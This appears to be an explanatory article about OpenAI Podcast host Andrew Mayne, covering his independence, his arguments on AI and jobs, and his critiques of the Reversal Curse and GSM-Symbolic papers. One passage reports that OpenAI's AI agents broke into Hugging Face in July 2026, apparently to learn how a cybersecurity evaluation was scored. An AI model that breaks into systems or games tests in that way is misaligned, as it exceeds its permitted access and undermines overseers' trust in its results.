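Patwardhan leads the team that runs OpenAI's frontier evaluations, the tests of its most capable models. In Episode 21 she and Mayne discussed why old benchmarks had become too easy, what makes a good one, and how benchmarks can break or models can game them. The longest chapter, at more than eight minutes, is about testing models on real scientific work. The next longest covers how OpenAI tracks progress at the frontier.

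A company show is limited on this subject because OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its models score, and here its own head of testing explained the tests to its own interviewer. Her team also knows things about the tests that few outsiders could.

### Is he still the host?

Episode 21 is the last that Mayne certainly presented. When it came out, OpenAI was still promoting the show as "Andrew Mayne in conversation with OpenAI". By 19 November 2026, the tagline on the hosting service Acast was "Conversations with OpenAI", and OpenAI named no host in its description of Episode 22.

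The missing name means little by itself. The descriptions of Episodes 11 to 14, 16, 18 and 20 don't name a host either, and OpenAI still billed the whole show as Mayne's when Episodes 11 to 14 came out. The new tagline is better evidence of a change, though OpenAI could also have chosen it to allow for other presenters. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a replacement, and Mayne's undated speaking page lists him as the host. He may well still have the job, but nothing since June confirms it.

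Episode 22, about AI in motor racing, is also hard to date, but it came out between Episode 21 in June 2026 and 19 November. The show had slowed from ten episodes in about the first half of the year to one in the following five months.

The most serious incident in OpenAI's recent history came during those months, when a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. By 19 November, the OpenAI Podcast had not devoted an episode to it. Altman discussed the break-in on a podcast that wasn't OpenAI's. Sources' *Trailer* said he would talk about the hack and slowing research in an interview due on 1 September.

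The subject would have suited Mayne's show. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the attack in August, found that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and that their main motive seemed to be learning how it was scored. Mayne had discussed the gaming of tests with Patwardhan only weeks before. OpenAI's staff may have had legal reasons to say little, and the show was barely publishing. Still, it discussed racing cars and did not mention the break-in, so it was an incomplete source of news about the company.

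### How independent is he?

The OpenAI Podcast's title makes clear that it isn't outside journalism, but Mayne's own interests are harder for a listener to see. In the Model Spec episode, he introduced himself by name and did not mention that he used to work for OpenAI, that he advises companies on AI or that he invests in AI. The show's general description omits these facts too. Neither that description nor his speaking page discloses whether OpenAI pays him to host or whether he kept any shares in the company.

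Zero Shot makes the question more pressing. Mayne's knowledge from working at OpenAI was more than two years old when TechCrunch reported on the fund, and regular conversations with the company's researchers are one way to keep it current. The podcast has also covered biology, education and robotics, all fields the fund invests in. There is no sign that Mayne has used confidential information or steered an interview to help an investment. But his selling point as an investor is insight into OpenAI, so he benefits from being close to the company, and he might lose that closeness if he embarrassed his guests.

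The case for the show is that it gives Mayne access to people with direct knowledge. Chen told him about Sutskever's ten questions and Wolfe described the model that might secretly favour a developer, and both accounts are unflattering. Mayne got them by asking friendly, well-informed questions, and he knew enough about the work to follow the answers. An adversarial interviewer might have been referred to a press officer instead. The show also has long interviews with researchers and network engineers, whose work is hard to explain in a short news story.

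Mayne's show has lacked guests with a reason to disagree. The journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose took the opposite approach when they started a twice-weekly AI podcast with NPR in October 2026. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), their guests in the second episode were two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who wanted to tell their side of the story. Mayne's show would probably not book them.

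No critic appears to have attacked Mayne by name over this, perhaps because his role is so plain or because few media critics review company podcasts. His interviews are good evidence of how OpenAI's staff understand their work and what they are willing to say about it in public, but much weaker evidence that the company's account is right, because he seldom asks for the figures that would test it.

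## What does he argue about AI's abilities, jobs and risks?

Mayne thinks critics underestimate what AI models can do, yet he expects AI to create more work for people than it destroys. These views are in tension, because the more a machine can do, the less obvious it is why anyone would pay a person to do it. He addressed this tension at length in *In the AI Economy, There Will Be Zero Percent Unemployment*, an essay in the June 2024 issue of the libertarian magazine Reason.

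### Growth, new jobs and retraining

After OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024, entertainment and investment firms called Mayne urgently, some because they feared for their business and others because they wanted a share of whatever replaced it. He expected such disruption to continue but predicted "the longest period of economic growth and lowest unemployment in history", with a well-paid career for virtually anyone who wanted one. He advises companies on adopting AI and now invests in it, so he gains if people share his optimism.

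Mayne argues that a company that automates a task cuts its costs, and can then lower its prices or keep the profit until a competitor undercuts it. Either way, money becomes available for something else. He writes that if the tax preparer H&R Block replaced 90 percent of its seasonal staff with AI, its profits would soar, the money would go elsewhere in the economy, and the resulting growth would create better opportunities for the accountants. He doesn't support that last claim well enough, since the money could easily go to something that employs few people. He concedes that growth alone doesn't guarantee that every group of workers will benefit.

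He points out that the US economy grew from $11 trillion to $27 trillion in 20 years while technology was wrecking whole industries. Adjusted for inflation, the economy still grew by about half.

Mayne then argues that growth creates jobs nobody foresees. A portrait painter in 1838, around the time of the first photograph of a person, could not have imagined the film industry. *Avengers: Endgame* alone employed 4,308 people, more than half the size of the US Army in 1838. He also cites the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. But such bad forecasts should also make people cautious about Mayne's own, which extends to 2074.

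On retraining, he accepts that the US government spends about $20 billion a year on job programmes with little result, but thinks they fail because they start after a town's factory has closed. People retrain successfully all the time when they change roles, especially if the new job is similar to the old one and they can learn while still employed. His main example is the Second World War, when employers brought millions of women into factories and US unemployment fell to 0.8 percent in October 1944.

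The war is good evidence that people learn quickly when employers badly need them, but a poor guide to whether employers will need them once AI is widespread. Conscription removed millions of workers from the civilian workforce, whereas AI adds capacity to it.

Mayne's argument therefore depends on his final claim, that demand for intelligence and labour will always exceed the supply of machines. In August 2023, while still at OpenAI, he had told its online forum that AI tools amplify people and are "not replacements". In the Reason essay, he described the goal of commercial AI as "replacing neurons with transistors". He expected AI companies to build AI researchers that would become smarter than their makers but still increase demand for human researchers.

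### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Mayne bases this claim on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which shows that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything. He reverses Ricardo's example by having England buy Portuguese wine that it could make more cheaply at home. In Ricardo's figures, Portugal was the more efficient producer of both wine and cloth. The principle works the same way in either case.

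Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 units of care, and a person can do one unit of either. Ten people can then provide as much care in an hour as the AI. If they do, they give up 10 units of research, but the AI is free to do 100. So the people should do the care, even though the AI does it ten times as fast.

Ricardo's principle ensures a gain from trade, but people will earn a good wage only if machines stay scarce. If an hour of AI time rents for $1,000, a unit of care from the AI costs $100, so an employer will pay a person up to $100 an hour for the same work. If the rent falls to $5, the person can charge at most $0.50 an hour, even though nobody's abilities have changed and the person is still comparatively better at care.

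The economist Anton Korinek makes this objection formally. In the Complexity Science Hub interview *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, he said that AI could overtake human intelligence in more and more areas in the coming years. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the effect on wages. If some tasks always remain too complex to automate, wages may keep rising. If machines can eventually do everything people can, wages collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson also focus on the value of human expertise, not just the number of jobs, and their scenarios extend to human labour becoming completely obsolete.

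Mayne's best answer is that machines will stay scarce. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had so little computing capacity that it diverted supercomputers meant for training new models, and other companies then joined the rush for chips. Milkweed's *Compute as People* supports him with a rough estimate that existing chips could replace only about 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers, even if language models could do every white-collar task tomorrow. Companies would then bid up the price of AI time, so they'd be willing to pay a person more.

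This is a good reason to doubt that AI could replace everyone overnight, but a much weaker reason to expect high wages in 2074. A high price for AI time encourages companies to build more chips and power plants, so the shortage lasts only as long as something stops them. Mayne's own example of Nvidia shows how strong that incentive is. The company gained $2 trillion in market value and put its profits into better chips and robots.

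He could also reply that competition would make the things AI produces cheaper too. In the example, a unit of research costs $10 when AI time rents for $1,000 and five cents when it rents for $5. An hour of care pays for ten units of research either way. The only things the person can afford less of are those AI can't make cheap, such as land. But people need land for housing and food, and data centres compete for some of it. Scarce resources like land can also make the fall in wages worse in Korinek and Suh's model.

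Mayne later changed his argument. In *Will AI displace humans in the economy and culture?*, a blog post from October 2025 or later, he calls the question of how much computing power it takes to replace workers "unnecessarily reductive". He argues that customers may not prefer a fully automated service, and that a well-connected person using AI may beat AI working alone. He had hinted at this in the Reason essay with the example of Apple's shops, which kept hiring people after experts had said shopping was moving online.

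He discussed the same theme with the neuroscientist David Eagleman in *What will AI mean for the economy?*, an episode of the podcast Inner Cosmos about what remains distinctively human when machines are better at almost everything measurable. Their examples included Tom Cruise's stunts and the shortage of air-conditioner repairmen. The stunts are the more lasting example, presumably because audiences care that a real person took the risk, whereas a capable enough robot could end the shortage of repairmen.

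This newer argument is better because it doesn't depend on machines being scarce, but it applies to fewer workers. Many customers want a human actor or nurse, while hardly anyone cares whether a person processed their insurance claim. And a person working with AI outperforms AI alone only while the person contributes something, such as judgement, contacts or other people's trust.

### What the 2026 job figures can show

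US labour market data has so far given little support to either side. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That is low by historical standards and far from the mass unemployment some people fear, but it is five times the wartime rate Mayne used as his model, and hiring had stalled.

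In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no general loss of jobs to AI, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This would support Mayne's claim that changing jobs will become easier and more lucrative if the missing young workers found better jobs elsewhere, but would count against it if they took worse jobs or stopped looking. The unemployment rate wouldn't include those who had stopped looking.

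Neither figure can settle the long-run question, because Mayne and Korinek disagree most about an economy in which machines are plentiful and can do nearly everything better than people. Low unemployment before then is compatible with both views, since Korinek and Suh's model allows wages to rise for years before they collapse. Better evidence would come from how pay changes in jobs that AI can already do entirely, as the price of AI time falls.

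### The Reversal Curse

Mayne usually responds to a paper about the limits of AI models by trying a different prompt or training method. When researchers reported that GPT-4 was poor at visual puzzles, he wrote that they were "directionally correct" and then published a short addition to the prompt that improved the model's results. He took the same approach to two better-known papers, with mixed success.

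Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They further trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When they asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The problem persisted across model sizes.

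The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure was in what they learned from training, not in their ability to follow the logic. According to the researchers' summary, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, different prompts could sometimes get GPT-4 past the problem.

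Mayne (2023) replied on 14 November in *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*, blaming the way the researchers had arranged their training data. They had split each sentence between a prompt and a completion. Mayne left the prompt empty and put the whole sentence in the completion, so that the model would be trained to produce both halves. He trained GPT-3.5 this way on facts about a book falsely attributed to Tom Cruise, and it did better at naming Cruise when asked about the book.

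His result doesn't overturn the paper. One of the researchers replied that they had already trained on both halves of each sentence, as described in their appendix. Mayne's method also worked for Cruise but not for the fictional Hawthorne. Training a model repeatedly on one famous name may make it more likely to output that name. Asking about unrelated books would test whether the model attributes those to Cruise too.

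The researchers conceded that their best-known example, in which GPT-4 can name Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name, was a poor choice because she goes by different names. They stood by most of the others. Later experiments showed that training on reversed text as well can fix the problem. That fits the original diagnosis, because ordinary training teaches a model to predict the end of a sentence from its beginning, so a model trained on a fact in only one order gets no practice at producing it in the other. Mayne was right that the training method matters, but he hadn't shown that the researchers' method had caused the curse.

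### GSM-Symbolic

His reply to Apple's researchers has held up better. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school maths problems from a standard benchmark into templates so they could change the names and numbers. In another version, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In the best-known example, a question about how many kiwis someone picked mentions that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The added clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent, and the researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, not genuinely reasoning.

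Mayne objected that the paper grouped tiny models with leading ones, and he reported that a simple prompt dramatically improved the results. Learning Library's *Flaws in Apple's AI Reasoning Benchmark*, a transcript of a YouTube video, describes his method second-hand. The speaker credits "Andrew M" with adding a line that warned the model the question might contain something odd, and says performance improved by 90 percent.

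It isn't clear what that 90 percent measures. GPT-4o scored 63.0 percent on Apple's GSM-NoOp questions, which contain irrelevant clauses, down from 94.9 percent, and a 90 percent increase would take it past 100. The figure might refer to a weaker model, the share of errors removed or the final score. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Mayne presumably used examples from the paper or wrote his own.

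If the warning worked even roughly that well, it counters part of the paper's argument. A model that can ignore the small kiwis after a general warning must be able to work out which numbers matter, so its first mistake doesn't prove that it can't reason. The mistake does show that the model was unreliable without help, which matters to anyone who doesn't know that a question contains a trap. The warning could also make a model discard information it needs, so a fair test would include ordinary questions, much as Mayne tested his prompt about fish in a wallet with a sensible question about money.

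Two reanalyses from 2026 further weaken Apple's conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only half showed a statistically significant change in performance under the original prompt format.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested how the irrelevant clauses affected GPT-4o and two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 questions, 945 of which were usable. At first, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as Apple had found. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that a reasonable person might think relevant, which left 117 questions. On these, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. This was true even of GPT-4o, which Apple had tested in 2024, so newer models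 can't be the whole explanation.

That supports Mayne's view that the models were taking the questions in good faith. The filter favored the models, though. It removed a clause saying that some bags held a different weight last season, which most careful readers would ignore. Using one AI model to decide what is ambiguous may also have selected the questions that AI models answer easily. When another model filtered the questions, it kept 36 percent of them instead of 12 percent, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

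The broader claim that language models can't reason mathematically has become less plausible. Reordering familiar school problems could not have produced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture that the OpenAI Podcast covered.

### Risk and regulation

Mayne has said much less about risk than about jobs, and his comments on risk mostly concern how people use AI. In the August 2023 forum talk, one challenge he listed was that adopting AI too slowly or too quickly has drawbacks. He didn't say which worried him more or what the right speed would be.

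An audience member then asked whether people would stop learning if AI did their research for them. Mayne admitted that he sometimes copied code from GPT without reading it and just checked that it ran, which he called a bad practice. He compared this to a pilot who understands the basics of a jet engine but couldn't repair one. He found it scary that people might be building a world too complex for them, in which things "might really break". But he took comfort in AI also being a patient tutor for anyone who wants to understand the details.

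He was more definite about economic regulation in the Reason essay. He blamed India's post-independence permit system for decades of stalled development, and suggested that legislation and cautious investors had slowed Europe's growth. He thought universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was worth discussing but would probably address a problem that won't arise in the form people expect. These are arguments against protecting jobs and restricting technology in general, and it's unclear from them whether he would support safety tests for the most powerful models.

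The essay also mentions superintelligent AI, but only as a source of faster growth. Mayne does not appear to have published a view on whether such systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, or on what governments should do to prevent either.
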